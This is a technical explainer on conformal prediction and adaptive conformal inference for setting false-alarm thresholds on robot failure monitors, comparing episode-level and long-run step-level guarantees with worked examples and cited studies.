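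The same inequality gives a high-confidence limit on the error rate of a threshold already calibrated in the usual way. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits Vovk with the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most α + √(log(1/δ) / 2n). For 50 episodes, α = 10% and δ = 10%, this limit is 25%, while the exact Beta distribution gives 15.4%, so the Beta distribution is the better choice for calibration sets as small as those in robotics. Both results require calibration data that was not used to train the monitor. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that no comparable finite-sample results were then known for methods without such a separate set.

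Requiring high confidence also makes the monitor less sensitive. With 50 episodes and α = 10%, the fifth-highest peak is a high enough threshold for the marginal guarantee. For 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%, the threshold must be the second-highest peak, since the third-highest gives only 89% confidence. Raising the threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 3.9%, but the monitor then misses any failure whose highest score lies between the two thresholds.

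## How does adaptive conformal inference hold an error rate without assumptions about the data?

All the thresholds described so far come from calibration episodes and stay fixed after deployment. This includes the time-varying band, which robotics papers sometimes call "adaptive" even though false alarms don't change it. In adaptive conformal inference (ACI), "adaptive" means that the threshold changes in response to errors after deployment.

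Gibbs and Candès still read the threshold off past scores, but they replace the fixed α with a working level α_t. In round t, the threshold is the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the past scores. A level of 0.1 puts it above about 90% of them, and a lower level puts it higher. After each round the level changes:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the round was an error and 0 if not, α is the target error rate, and γ is the step size.

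For the door-closing arm, a round is one step, and an error is a failure score above the threshold. We assume the monitor only records its alarms, so the arm carries on after each one. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and any other step raises it by 0.0005. One error therefore cancels nine steps without an error. This ratio is the same for every step size, and it pulls the share of errors toward 10%.

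### Why the average holds

The proof begins by showing that the level cannot wander far. If α_t falls below 0, then 1 − α_t is above 1 and the method makes the threshold infinite. No score can exceed it, so the round cannot be an error and the level rises. The level can therefore fall only when it is at zero or above, and since one round moves it by less than γ, it never gets below −γ. At the other end, a level above 1 makes the threshold minus infinity. Every score exceeds that, and the resulting error brings the level back down. If the level starts between 0 and 1, then at all times

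−γ ≤ α_t ≤ 1 + γ.

Now add up the changes over T rounds, E of which were errors:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − E), and so E/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The distance between α_1 and α_{T+1} is at most max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ. Dividing that by γ gives the constant c in the c/T guarantee:

|E/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

This argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it holds even if an opponent picks each score after seeing the threshold. The level is a running tally of the errors, so whenever it returns to its starting value, the share of errors so far is exactly α.

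*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) generalizes the argument. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a parameter against the slope of a loss. If the steps have constant size and the parameter stays bounded, the slopes must average to zero over time. ACI is a special case with slope err_t − α, so an average slope of zero means an error rate of α.

### How long the average takes

With α and α_1 both 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 300 steps, the length of one full attempt at closing the door, it guarantees only that the share of errors is within about 60 percentage points of 10%. The bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about 60 full-length attempts.

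The bound uses the same constant, 181, for too many errors and too few, but the proof gives a smaller constant for too many. When errors exceed the target rate, the level falls, but by no more than 0.105, because it cannot go below −γ. The number of errors can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, whatever T is. In 300 steps that allows 30 + 21 = 51 errors, or 17%. The 181 comes from the case of too few errors, where the level can rise much further. If only too many errors matter, 2,100 steps are enough to bring the slack down to 0.01.

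The limit of 21 applies only when counting from the start. A long calm period allows a longer run of errors later. Suppose the scores stay below the entire calibration set for 1,800 steps. No errors occur, and the level rises from 0.1 to 1. If the scores then jump above the entire calibration set, the next 223 steps are all errors, because it takes that many to push the level below zero. The error rate over all 2,023 steps is still 11%, well within the bound.

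ACI did much better than this worst case on real data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of stocks, with a target error rate of 10%, and tracked the error rate over 500-day windows. They chose four stocks because a fixed level clearly failed on them, and ACI's local error rate on these stocks stayed within the range that independent 10% errors would produce. With the fixed level, the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. These results are good evidence that ACI can adapt to a market that changes over months, but the theorem guarantees only the long-run average error rate.

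### Errors repaid with silence

A larger step size reacts faster and also tightens the bound. With γ = 0.05 the bound is 19/T, so 1,900 steps are enough for a slack of 0.01. Each error now lowers the level by 0.045, and each step without one raises it by 0.005. If the first three steps are all errors, this happens:

| Step | Level | Threshold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | finite | yes |
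| 2 | 0.055 | finite | yes |
| 3 | 0.010 | finite | yes |
| 4 | −0.035 | infinite | impossible |
| 5 to 10 | −0.030 rising to −0.005 | infinite | impossible |
| 11 | 0.000 | highest past score | possible |

For seven steps, no score, however high, can raise an alarm. The error rate is 30% after step 10. If no further error occurs, it falls to 10% after step 30, when the level is back at 0.1. Part of that drop comes from the monitor being off rather than from a better threshold, because each of those seven steps counts as correct under the guarantee.

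The monitor can go silent earlier when the calibration set is small. If ACI uses the corrected rank (1 − α_t)(n + 1), 19 calibration scores give no finite threshold once α_t is below 1/20. The monitor in the table would then already be silent at step 3, after two errors.

A very large step size tightens the bound but makes the monitor nearly useless. With γ = 10, an error lowers the level by 9 and any other step raises it by 1. Starting from 0.1, an error takes the level to −8.9, and nine silent steps follow. If the first step is not an error, the level rises to 1.1, which forces an error at the second step, and eight silent steps follow. Either way, there is exactly one error in every ten steps, and only one step in ten depends on the score. The bound is now 1.09/T, which reaches 0.01 after 109 steps.

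### Rules that satisfy the average without looking

A monitor can also hold its error rate without using a score at all. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of "cheating" that predicts every possible value in 90% of rounds and no value in the other 10%. Similarly, a monitor could sound the alarm on every tenth step and stay off otherwise, whatever the robot is doing. After T steps, its error rate would be within about 1/T of 10% on any data, which is a tighter bound than ACI has at ordinary step sizes.

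Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the loophole as the difference between the "gap of average" and the "average of gaps". The probability of an error is 0 in each silent step, which is 0.1 below the 10% target, and 1 in each forced alarm, which is 0.9 above it. A tenth of the steps are forced alarms, so the average probability is exactly 10% and the gap of the average is zero. The average of the gaps is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however long the monitor runs.

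Requiring the right error probability at every step would close the loophole, but no useful method can guarantee that on arbitrary data. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, notes that if the next value can be anything, a prediction set with a 90% guarantee must cover at least 90% of the whole range on average. A random subset of that size, chosen without looking at any data, gives the same guarantee.

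ACI normally uses the score, but it sometimes behaves like the cheating rule. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) studied a variant of ACI that moves the threshold itself instead of the level. They considered the simplest case, with independent data from one fixed distribution and a score function that never changes. They proved that, with a constant step size, the method will infinitely often cover everything and infinitely often cover nothing. This happens because a long enough run of high or low scores eventually occurs by chance, and each round in such a run moves the threshold further toward one extreme.

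The guarantee is also two-sided, so the monitor must make errors even when nothing is going wrong. If the arm's scores drop below the entire calibration set and stay there, the level climbs until it passes 1, and the monitor then raises an alarm at any score. From then on, about one step in ten is an error. This makes sense for a weather forecast, because an interval that is never wrong is wider than it needs to be. There is no similar reason for a robot monitor to raise alarms at a fixed rate, since a run of successful attempts may just mean that the robot is working.

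### Control over shorter stretches

Bastani and colleagues' remedy is to require threshold-calibrated coverage, which means the error rate must meet its target separately for the rounds that used each threshold, or each narrow range of thresholds. The cheating rule fails this test because its error rate is 0% whenever the threshold is infinite and 100% whenever it is minus infinity. Their algorithm meets the requirement on arbitrary data. But the error rate is still averaged over rounds that may be far apart in time, and the algorithm can be slow to react.

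Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, aimed to control the error rate within short periods. Their method, DtACI, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes (eight in their experiments, from 0.001 to 0.128) and gives more weight to the copies with smaller recent losses. To compute the losses for each round, it finds the highest level that would have avoided an error and measures how far each copy's level was from it. With α = 0.1, the loss per unit of distance is nine times as large for a copy whose level was too high, and which therefore made an error, as for one whose level was too low.

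The resulting guarantee bounds regret, the extra loss compared with a sequence of good levels that may change over time. For arbitrary data, the average regret is small over any interval of a length chosen in advance (500 rounds in Gibbs and Candès's experiments), provided the interval is long and the best level moves little within it. This does not directly bound the local error rate. To get a statement about local error rates, Gibbs and Candès have to assume that, given the past, the next round's best level has at least some minimum probability density everywhere between 0 and 1, and that the error probability changes smoothly with the level. The first assumption fits robot failure scores badly because successive scores from one attempt follow each other closely.

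In simulations with abrupt changes, DtACI followed the best level more closely than Bastani and colleagues' method, which hardly adjusted. DtACI did slightly worse when nothing changed. It also has a weaker guarantee than ACI, because its long-run error rate is exactly α only if two of its tuning parameters shrink to zero over time. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them in changing environments, and they found the bias from not doing so too small to matter in their examples.

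Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, removed the need to choose an interval length. Their method starts a new copy of the online learner in every round and gives the copies different lifetimes, which yields a near-optimal regret bound for intervals of all lengths at once. They warn that regret bounds and coverage bounds do not imply each other without further assumptions. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, showed when one does imply the other. Low ordinary regret, measured against the best single threshold in hindsight, ensures the right error rate if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the threshold does not depend on the current input, but not on arbitrary data. Low swap regret, a stricter condition that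 requires low regret separately over the rounds that used each threshold, is equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage if the scores are spread smoothly enough.

Ramalingam and colleagues also extended ACI to hold the average error rate within groups of rounds, even when the groups overlap. An operator could, for example, hold the target rate both on door tasks and on tasks done in poor light. For each group, the number of errors differs from its target by at most an amount that grows like √T, where T counts all rounds, so the guarantee is weak for a group that comes up rarely.

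### Steps that shrink, and drift detection

Angelopoulos and colleagues' cure for the endless swings is to make the steps smaller over time. If the scores lie between 0 and B and the step sizes η_t never increase, the error rate after T rounds is within

(B + η_1) / (η_T · T)

of the target, on any data. With steps of t^(−0.6) and B = 1, this is 2/T^0.4. If the data are also independent draws from one distribution, the score function is fixed and the right threshold is unique, the threshold converges to it. If the scores have a continuous distribution as well, the error probability of each single round approaches α.

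With these shrinking steps, the guarantee on arbitrary data tightens much more slowly. The slack falls to 0.01 only after about 566,000 rounds, compared with 2,100 for a constant step of 0.05. The method also adapts more slowly over time. By round 100,000 the step is 0.001, so if a change in conditions leaves the threshold 0.2 too low, correcting it would take more than 200 errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using a larger step whenever the data seem to have changed, and they prove that the long-run average guarantee still holds if such resets are rare enough.

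Liang and colleagues control every round's error probability, not only the average, by assuming that the rounds are independent, though the distribution may still change abruptly or gradually. Their method, DriftOCP, keeps one threshold until the number of errors in some recent window is further from its target than chance would explain, then starts again with fresh data. With N abrupt changes in T rounds, the average gap between a round's error probability and the target is at most of order √((N + 1)/T), up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method using only past scores can do better in general.

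Two things limit how useful this is for a robot. Successive steps of one attempt are not independent, so a round would have to be a whole episode. The constants in the theorem are also large. If α is 10% and a change around round 10,000 made every later round an error, a detector set as the theorem requires would need about 7,500 errors to detect the change. A usable detector would have to be more sensitive than the theorem allows.

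### What a tight average costs

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some of ACI's swings are unavoidable for any method that keeps its average error rate this close to the target. An ideal monitor would know the distribution of the scores and err with probability exactly 10% in every round, independently of the other rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it would make 1,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. ACI with γ = 0.05 never exceeds its target by more than 3 errors or falls short by more than 19. The ideal monitor would often fall outside those limits, so a method that always stays within them has to depart from the ideal repeatedly.

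Gui and colleagues study methods whose error rate over T rounds must stay within κ/T^β of α. They count the rounds in which a method and the ideal monitor disagree about whether an error occurs. When β is at most 1/2, the smallest count that any method can guarantee grows like √T, no faster than for ordinary conformal prediction, which is not subject to such a limit. For larger β, it grows like T^β. ACI with a constant step has β = 1, so the share of rounds with a disagreement does not shrink as T grows, even if conditions never change.

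They also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses the ordinary conformal threshold, recomputed from all past rounds, and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the limit. The override covers everything when one more error would be too many, and nothing when one more correct round would leave too few errors. With β = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the error count may stray from its target by 315 in 10,000 rounds, which is more than ten standard deviations. With that much room, the override did almost no harm in simulations on unchanging data. But after a change in conditions, such a monitor could make hundreds of extra errors before the override took effect, and the override would still limit errors by raising no alarms.

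This result covers only error rates. Srinivas also requires the prediction sets to be small, which for a monitor means a threshold low enough to catch failures. On exchangeable data, a method can come close to the target error rate with intervals no longer than the best fixed interval in hindsight. On arbitrary data, any method that keeps its intervals within a constant factor of that length must make several times as many errors as the target allows on some sequences. No single method is best in both settings, because a method that keeps its intervals short on every sequence must make extra errors even on some independent data from a single distribution.

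## Does a low long-run error rate limit the alarms in one episode?

A low long-run error rate limits the alarms in one episode only if the rate is far lower than the levels people normally choose. When ACI treats each step as a round, it averages errors over steps. The owner of the door-closing arm cares about how many attempts have false alarms, and the same number of alarmed steps can fall in a few attempts or in all of them.

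Take N successful episodes of T steps each, in a test where the monitor only records its alarms. Let a be the share of steps with an alarm and p the share of episodes with at least one. Then

a ≤ p ≤ min(1, aT).

To prove this, suppose M episodes contain an alarm. Each has between 1 and T alarmed steps, so the total number of alarmed steps is between M and MT. Dividing by NT, the total number of steps, gives p/T ≤ a ≤ p, and p is at most 1.

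For the arm, 100 full-length attempts make 30,000 steps. If a is 10%, 3,000 of those steps have an alarm. These alarms might fill ten attempts from start to finish and leave the other 90 without any, or there might be 30 in every attempt. The long-run average is 10% either way.

If episodes differ in length, p is still at most a times the average length, but p can be smaller than a. For example, if one episode takes 300 steps with an alarm at every step, and nine take 100 steps each with no alarm, then 25% of steps have an alarm but only 10% of episodes do.

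### Why scattered alarms are worse

An episode with an alarm has aT/p alarmed steps on average, so a and p together show whether alarms come in long stretches or singly. *Investigation of FWER and Power for Methodological Changes* (2025) interprets a similar pair of numbers this way for software that finds when two groups of curves differ. It treats the errors as sporadic if many simulations contain a false finding but the rate of false findings at a typical time point is low. Sporadic errors are the more harmful kind for a monitor that stops the arm, because one false alarm ends the whole attempt.

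The robot's 3,000 alarmed steps do the least damage if they all fall in the same ten attempts. People who use prediction intervals often want errors spread out instead. In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) consider forecasts of patients' blood counts over several visits. They want the misses scattered across patients and visits, so that no patient's intervals are wrong every time. That makes sense if a doctor acts on each interval separately.

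ACI tends to spread false alarms across attempts, because it raises the threshold during an unusual attempt with high scores and lowers it during calm ones. A fixed threshold would leave the alarms clustered in the unusual attempt without adding any to the calm ones.

Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, measured how often ACI's prediction bands contain a whole path. They simulated 100-step paths, a tenth of which had ten times the noise variance of the rest, and used ACI to predict each next position with a band meant to contain it 90% of the time. The share of paths that stayed inside the band at every step was 0.000 for every dataset size tested, from 200 to 10,000 paths. This is about what one would expect, because if each step had an independent 10% chance of an error, only one path in 38,000 would have none. Bands they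 calibrated on whole paths contained 90% to 92% of them, but were 2.6 to 2.8 times as wide as ACI's.

Zhou and colleagues consider vehicles that must stay inside predicted zones. Under ACI, each vehicle could leave its zone many times and still spend 90% of its time inside. If leaving the zone can cause a severe accident, possibly none would arrive safely. Other work on conformal forecasting draws the same distinction. Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* that ACI "does not provide simultaneous coverage". Wang and Hyndman (2024) state in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* that their own long-run guarantee does not cover a whole future path at once.

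### Limiting alarms per episode through the step rate

One can still try to control p by choosing a very small value of a. Guaranteeing that p is at most 5% when T is 300 requires aT to be at most 0.05, so a must be at most about 0.00017, or one alarmed step in 6,000.

The inequality p ≤ aT is a form of the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Roboticists use it for whole trajectories. For example, *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds up the error rates at every time when a planner checks for collisions. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) writes the same bound for k steps as min{1, kα}.

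*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that the union bound is often too loose because errors at different steps can be strongly correlated. The union bound also needs more data. Calibrating each of the 300 steps separately at a level of 0.05/300 takes at least 5,999 successful episodes, compared with 19 for a threshold based on each episode's highest score. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a method that divided its error allowance among the steps produced bands as wide as the entire range of the data. The bands contained at least 99.4% of paths when the target was 90%.

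ACI could target such a rate directly. With a target and starting level of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.005, the bound of Gibbs and Candès allows the error rate over T steps to deviate from the target by up to about 201/T. It therefore guarantees a rate below 0.00017 only after about three million steps, or ten thousand full-length attempts.

The one-sided version of the bound, which limits only an excess of errors, is far better. The number of errors can exceed its target by at most 1.02, so the guarantee holds after about 15,300 steps, or 51 attempts. But ACI achieves this by switching the monitor off after an alarm. One alarm takes the level from 0.0001 to about −0.0049, and each later step raises it by 0.0000005. The threshold is infinite while the level is negative, which lasts about 9,800 steps, so the monitor would miss every failure in the next 32 full-length attempts.

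The proof no longer holds if the level is limited to prevent this silence. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, keeps ACI's level between two fixed limits but still states a c/T-type bound for any data. Once the level reaches its lower limit, further errors can't lower it. If the threshold there is finite, an unbroken run of scores above it would make every step an error. The paper found that measured coverage was much closer to the target than its bound required, but results on its datasets don't guarantee this for every sequence.

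ACI's bound cannot rule out even one alarm at any step size, because the constant c is always greater than 1 and the permitted deviation c/T is therefore always more than one step in T. *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines ACI with calibration on whole trajectories in a theorem that holds for one new trajectory with high probability. However, the theorem limits only the share of steps at which a robot's prediction error exceeds an allowed radius, and the limit includes a c/T term. With a 10% target, a step size of 0.05 and 300 steps, it would permit at least 49 such steps.

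### Independent alarms and average waiting times

The two extremes, alarms that fill an episode and alarms that never share one, are both unlikely in practice. If alarms are independent and each step has a 0.001 chance of one, the chance of at least one in 300 steps is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%.

The union bound gives 30%. Reducing the chance to 5% would again require a rate of about 0.00017 per step, so assuming independence hardly helps when p has to be small.

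The formula also gives an upper limit when errors are not independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves this for decisions made in stages. If the chance of an error at each stage, given no earlier errors, is never more than 0.001, the chance of any error in 300 stages is at most 26%. An average rate of 0.001 over all steps does not guarantee this limit.

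A false-alarm rate of 0.001 per step can also sound safer when stated as an average wait of 1,000 steps. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) explains three limits that statisticians distinguish when monitoring data streams: a minimum average time to the first false alarm, a maximum chance of a false alarm by a given time, and a maximum chance of a false alarm ever. If the tests are independent and each has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the average wait is 1,000 steps, but a false alarm is certain eventually. The episode-level guarantee is the second kind of limit, where the given time is the end of the episode.

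A monitor that averages a long time between false alarms can still raise one early. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes an alarm for heart-attack patients that averages about 180 measurements before a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm within the first 60 measurements is 28%. Among patients who survived, 39% had an alarm that early, which the paper attributes to real changes in their potassium levels.

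### From episodes back to steps

Conversely, an episode-level guarantee at α limits the expected share of steps with a false alarm in a new successful episode to α. This share is zero if there is no alarm and at most one if there is, so its expected value can't exceed the chance of any alarm. The step rate is usually much lower than the episode rate. If false alarms occur in 5% of attempts and last 30 of the 300 steps in each of those attempts, only 0.5% of all steps have one.

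The per-episode guarantee holds only when the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and it limits the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets, not the rate of the particular threshold in use. If a heavier door pushes every score above a fixed threshold, every step of every attempt has an alarm. ACI would still bring the share of steps with alarms back toward its target, but perhaps with some alarms in every attempt. So neither guarantee implies the other in general.

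One monitor can have a version of both guarantees. Zhou and colleagues first run ACI on each calibration path and record the largest distance by which the path leaves ACI's band. They then widen the band for a new path by a conformal quantile of those distances. For the arm, this adds a fixed margin to ACI's moving threshold. If the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, the chance of any alarm during it is at most α. If it isn't, the monitor still raises no more alarms than ACI's original threshold would, as long as ACI keeps adjusting to crossings of that original threshold.

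Zhou and colleagues state that the long-run share of errors then equals ACI's target. Because widening the band can remove errors, their argument shows only that the share is no higher than the target, which is enough for a false-alarm limit.

### When the alarm ends the episode

All these step counts assume that the robot continues after an alarm. In service, it stops at the first alarm, so each attempt has at most one alarmed step.

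In the earlier example, each of the 100 attempts had 30 alarmed steps, and all would have succeeded. If the arm stops at the first alarm, and that alarm comes halfway through on average, the arm runs only 15,000 steps and the monitor raises 100 alarms. The share of steps with an alarm falls from 10% to 0.67%, although the monitor stops every attempt. If the 3,000 alarmed steps instead fill ten attempts, the arm stops at the first step of each of those ten. It then runs 27,010 steps across all 100 attempts, and the monitor raises ten alarms, a rate of 0.04%.

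The episode-level rate is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. It is the same in both kinds of test because stopping the arm cannot affect the scores that came before the alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* both flag an episode at the first crossing, so their false-alarm rates do not depend on what the robot does next.

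An adaptive threshold with a per-step target would make the problem worse. Since 0.67% is far below a 10% target, ACI would lower the threshold to produce more alarms. To reach 10%, the arm would have to stop once every ten steps on average, or about 3,000 times in 30,000 steps. The remaining 27,000 steps would be enough for at most 90 complete attempts.

Counting alarms per hour of operation has a related problem, because each alarm also affects how long the robot runs. For monitors that restart after an alarm, *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that limiting the expected number of alarms at every fixed time does not guarantee the same rate when alarms are counted at a time that depends on the data, such as when a log ends at an alarm.

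A log of stopped attempts can still give the episode-level rate. For each step t, divide the number of attempts that the monitor stopped at that step by the number still running when it began, and call the result h_t. If all the attempts would have succeeded and taken T steps, then

p = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

The table compares the two guarantees at α = 5%, counting each step as one round of ACI. The last row assumes the robot carries on after alarms.

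| | Episode-level guarantee | ACI's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole successful episode | One step |
| Randomness | Probability over the calibration set and the new episode | None needed; holds for every sequence of scores |
| Assumption | New and calibration episodes are exchangeable | None about the data, but ACI must learn after each step whether it was an error |
| Horizon | One new episode | All steps since the start, with a margin of c/T |
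| In 100 successful episodes of 300 steps | At most 5 episodes with an alarm, on average | About 1,500 steps with an alarm, in anywhere from 5 to 100 episodes |

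## What goes wrong when an adaptive threshold runs a failure monitor?

ACI updates its threshold after every round, based on whether that round was an error. In volatility forecasting, this is known at the end of each trading day. With a failure monitor, it often takes longer to find out, because an alarm at step 101 is false only if the attempt would have succeeded, and the attempt may run to step 300. Updating the threshold at step 102 therefore requires a guess. The simplest is to count every alarm as an error, but then the threshold rises while the robot is failing.

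### A threshold that rises during a failure

Suppose the door-closing arm loses its grip on the handle at step 101. Its failure score jumps from 0.30 to 0.70 and stays there until the time limit. The monitor uses the variant of ACI that moves the threshold itself, with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each step without one lowers it by 0.005. The monitor only records its alarms.

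| Step | Score | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.70 | 0.500 | yes |
| 102 | 0.70 | 0.545 | yes |
| 103 | 0.70 | 0.590 | yes |
| 104 | 0.70 | 0.635 | yes |
| 105 | 0.70 | 0.680 | yes |
| 106 to 111 | 0.70 | 0.725 falling to 0.700 | no |
| 112 | 0.70 | 0.695 | yes |
| 113 to 121 | 0.70 | 0.740 falling to 0.700 | no |
| 122 | 0.70 | 0.695 | yes |

From step 112 on, the monitor raises one alarm every ten steps, although the arm is no closer to closing the door. If the arm had kept its grip and the score had stayed at 0.30, the threshold would have fallen to 0.30 in about 40 steps, and the monitor would also have raised one alarm every ten steps. The frequency of alarms therefore soon stops distinguishing a failing attempt from a good one.

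If the first alarm stops the arm, the threshold's later rise is harmless in that attempt. The rise matters if the monitor only warns an operator, because the warnings would become less frequent. It also matters if the monitor waits for, say, ten alarms in a row before stopping the arm, so that a single spike doesn't stop it. In this example there are never more than five alarms in a row, so the arm would continue until the time limit.

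The monitor can instead wait for the outcome before updating. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes ACI when every verdict arrives d steps late. The method then splits into d separate copies of ACI, each of which updates once every d steps. If every attempt takes 300 steps and the delay is also 300, each step position in an attempt has its own level, which updates once per attempt. The usual bound holds for each copy, so the combined bound is d times as loose. With the 10% target and step size of 0.005 used earlier, the combined bound reaches one percentage point after 18,100 attempts instead of 18,100 steps. Even then, it would limit only the share of steps with a false alarm.

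When verdicts arrive late, a single shared threshold can instead overshoot, because many predictions go out before the effect of an update becomes visible, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026). If a successful attempt had an alarm at all 300 steps, adding up the corrections at the end would raise the arm's threshold by 13.5, on a scale where scores lie between 0 and 1. The threshold would then need 2,700 steps without an alarm, or nine full attempts, to come back down. The paper's method avoids such jumps by averaging the corrections that arrive together. For a robot whose verdicts all arrive at the end of the attempt, this amounts to one update per episode.

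### One allowance for all alarms

If the threshold updates only once per episode, each round is a whole episode, and the monitor compares the episode's highest score with a threshold that stays fixed until the episode ends. This removes the mismatch between steps and episodes. But if every episode with an alarm still counts as an error, the method holds the share of all episodes with an alarm at the target, and correct alarms count toward that share just as false ones do.

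Let p be the share of episodes that fail, d the share of failures with an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate among successes. In the long run,

p·d + (1 − p)·f = α, and therefore d ≤ α/p.

If 40 of every 100 episodes fail and α is 10%, only ten episodes can contain an alarm. Even a perfect score, which ranks every failure above every success, can then flag at most 10 of the 40 failures, or 25%. It would raise no false alarms, although the operator was willing to accept six among the 60 successes. If conditions worsen and 60% of episodes fail, the ceiling drops to 17%, so the monitor catches a smaller share of failures when there are more of them. If a robot fails in only 2% of episodes, the method has to raise false alarms in at least 8% of successes to reach the 10% alarm rate.

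Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured this effect on simulated robot tasks. When their monitor updated its threshold after every episode with a 10% target, it raised false alarms in 0.5% of successes and flagged 29% of failures. When it updated only after successes, it raised false alarms in 8.2% of successes and flagged 94% of failures. The 29% is close to the most that a 10% alarm rate across all episodes would allow if a third of them failed, since even a perfect score could then flag at most 30% of failures. The recorded failure rates in this test ranged from 17% to 78% depending on conditions.

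The 94% shows what the update rule changed, but not whether the monitor gave useful warning. It counts alarms raised at any time before the step limit, and all the simulated failures ran to that limit. On the same family of tasks, a score based only on elapsed time would have flagged every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%.

### Moving the threshold only after successes

SFF, the monitor of Jadhav and colleagues, changes in two ways after deployment. Its score comes from a small neural network that takes the VLA's internal activations as input. After each episode, SFF refits the network's last, linear layer to predict the outcomes seen so far, leaving the hidden layers as they were after offline training. A penalty keeps the last layer close to its original version while outcomes are few, and older outcomes gradually lose weight.

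The threshold follows a separate rule. An alarm can be false only in a successful episode, so failures leave the threshold where it is. After a success,

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 − α) if the episode contained an alarm, and

new threshold = old threshold − η × α if it did not.

Here η is the step size, and the comparison uses the episode's highest score, clipped between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the threshold again moves up by 0.045 or down by 0.005. It starts at the conformal threshold from successful calibration episodes.

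This is ACI with successful episodes as its rounds, so the same adding-up argument gives a bound. After N successes,

|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηN),

which is 21/N for η = 0.05. The bound holds for any sequence of scores between 0 and 1, including scores from a layer that keeps changing. Unlike ACI run on steps, it limits the share of successful episodes that contain a false alarm. It remains a long-run average, though. After 100 successes it allows the rate to be 21 percentage points off target, and after 1,000 about two.

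The limit on excess false alarms is tighter. Clipped scores never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 or more rules out further alarms, and the threshold can never exceed 1.045. If it starts at 0.70, the number of false alarms can exceed its target by at most (1.045 − 0.70)/0.05 = 6.9, so the first 100 successes can contain at most 16 false alarms.

The rule can still switch the monitor off. After a false alarm lifts the threshold above 1, it can take up to nine successful episodes before any score can raise an alarm again. The threshold updates only after successes, so it recovers more slowly when a robot fails often. If 78% of episodes fail, the worst-case wait of nine successes lasts about 41 episodes on average, and the monitor would miss all of the roughly 32 failures among them.

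### Simulated drifts

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF with SmolVLA, a small open VLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. To create harmful drifts, they dimmed the light, recolored objects, moved the camera, or imitated wear by making the fingers slippery or the actions weaker. One compound drift combined the light and object changes, and one harmless drift recolored the walls. They used separate episodes to set the strength of each harmful drift, aiming for a failure rate near 40%. Each test stream began with 200 episodes under normal conditions, of which 140 trained the network and 60 set the first threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes followed, each under one condition, and SFF received no signal when the condition changed. They designed SFF on one suite of tasks, fixed its settings for each suite, and then ran five test suites. One of these used perturbations from LIBERO-Plus,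 an existing benchmark, instead of their own.

SFF's false-alarm rates ranged from 8.2% to 8.9% across the suites, against a target of 10%. The fixed time-varying band from *SAFE* had rates from 8.2% to 23.2%. An average can hide a burst of false alarms right after a change, so Jadhav and colleagues also looked at the first 20 episodes of each new condition. The rates were 10% to 12% in those episodes and 9% to 10% in the next 40. These rates are much better than the bound requires, because 21/N is far too loose to be useful over 60 episodes.

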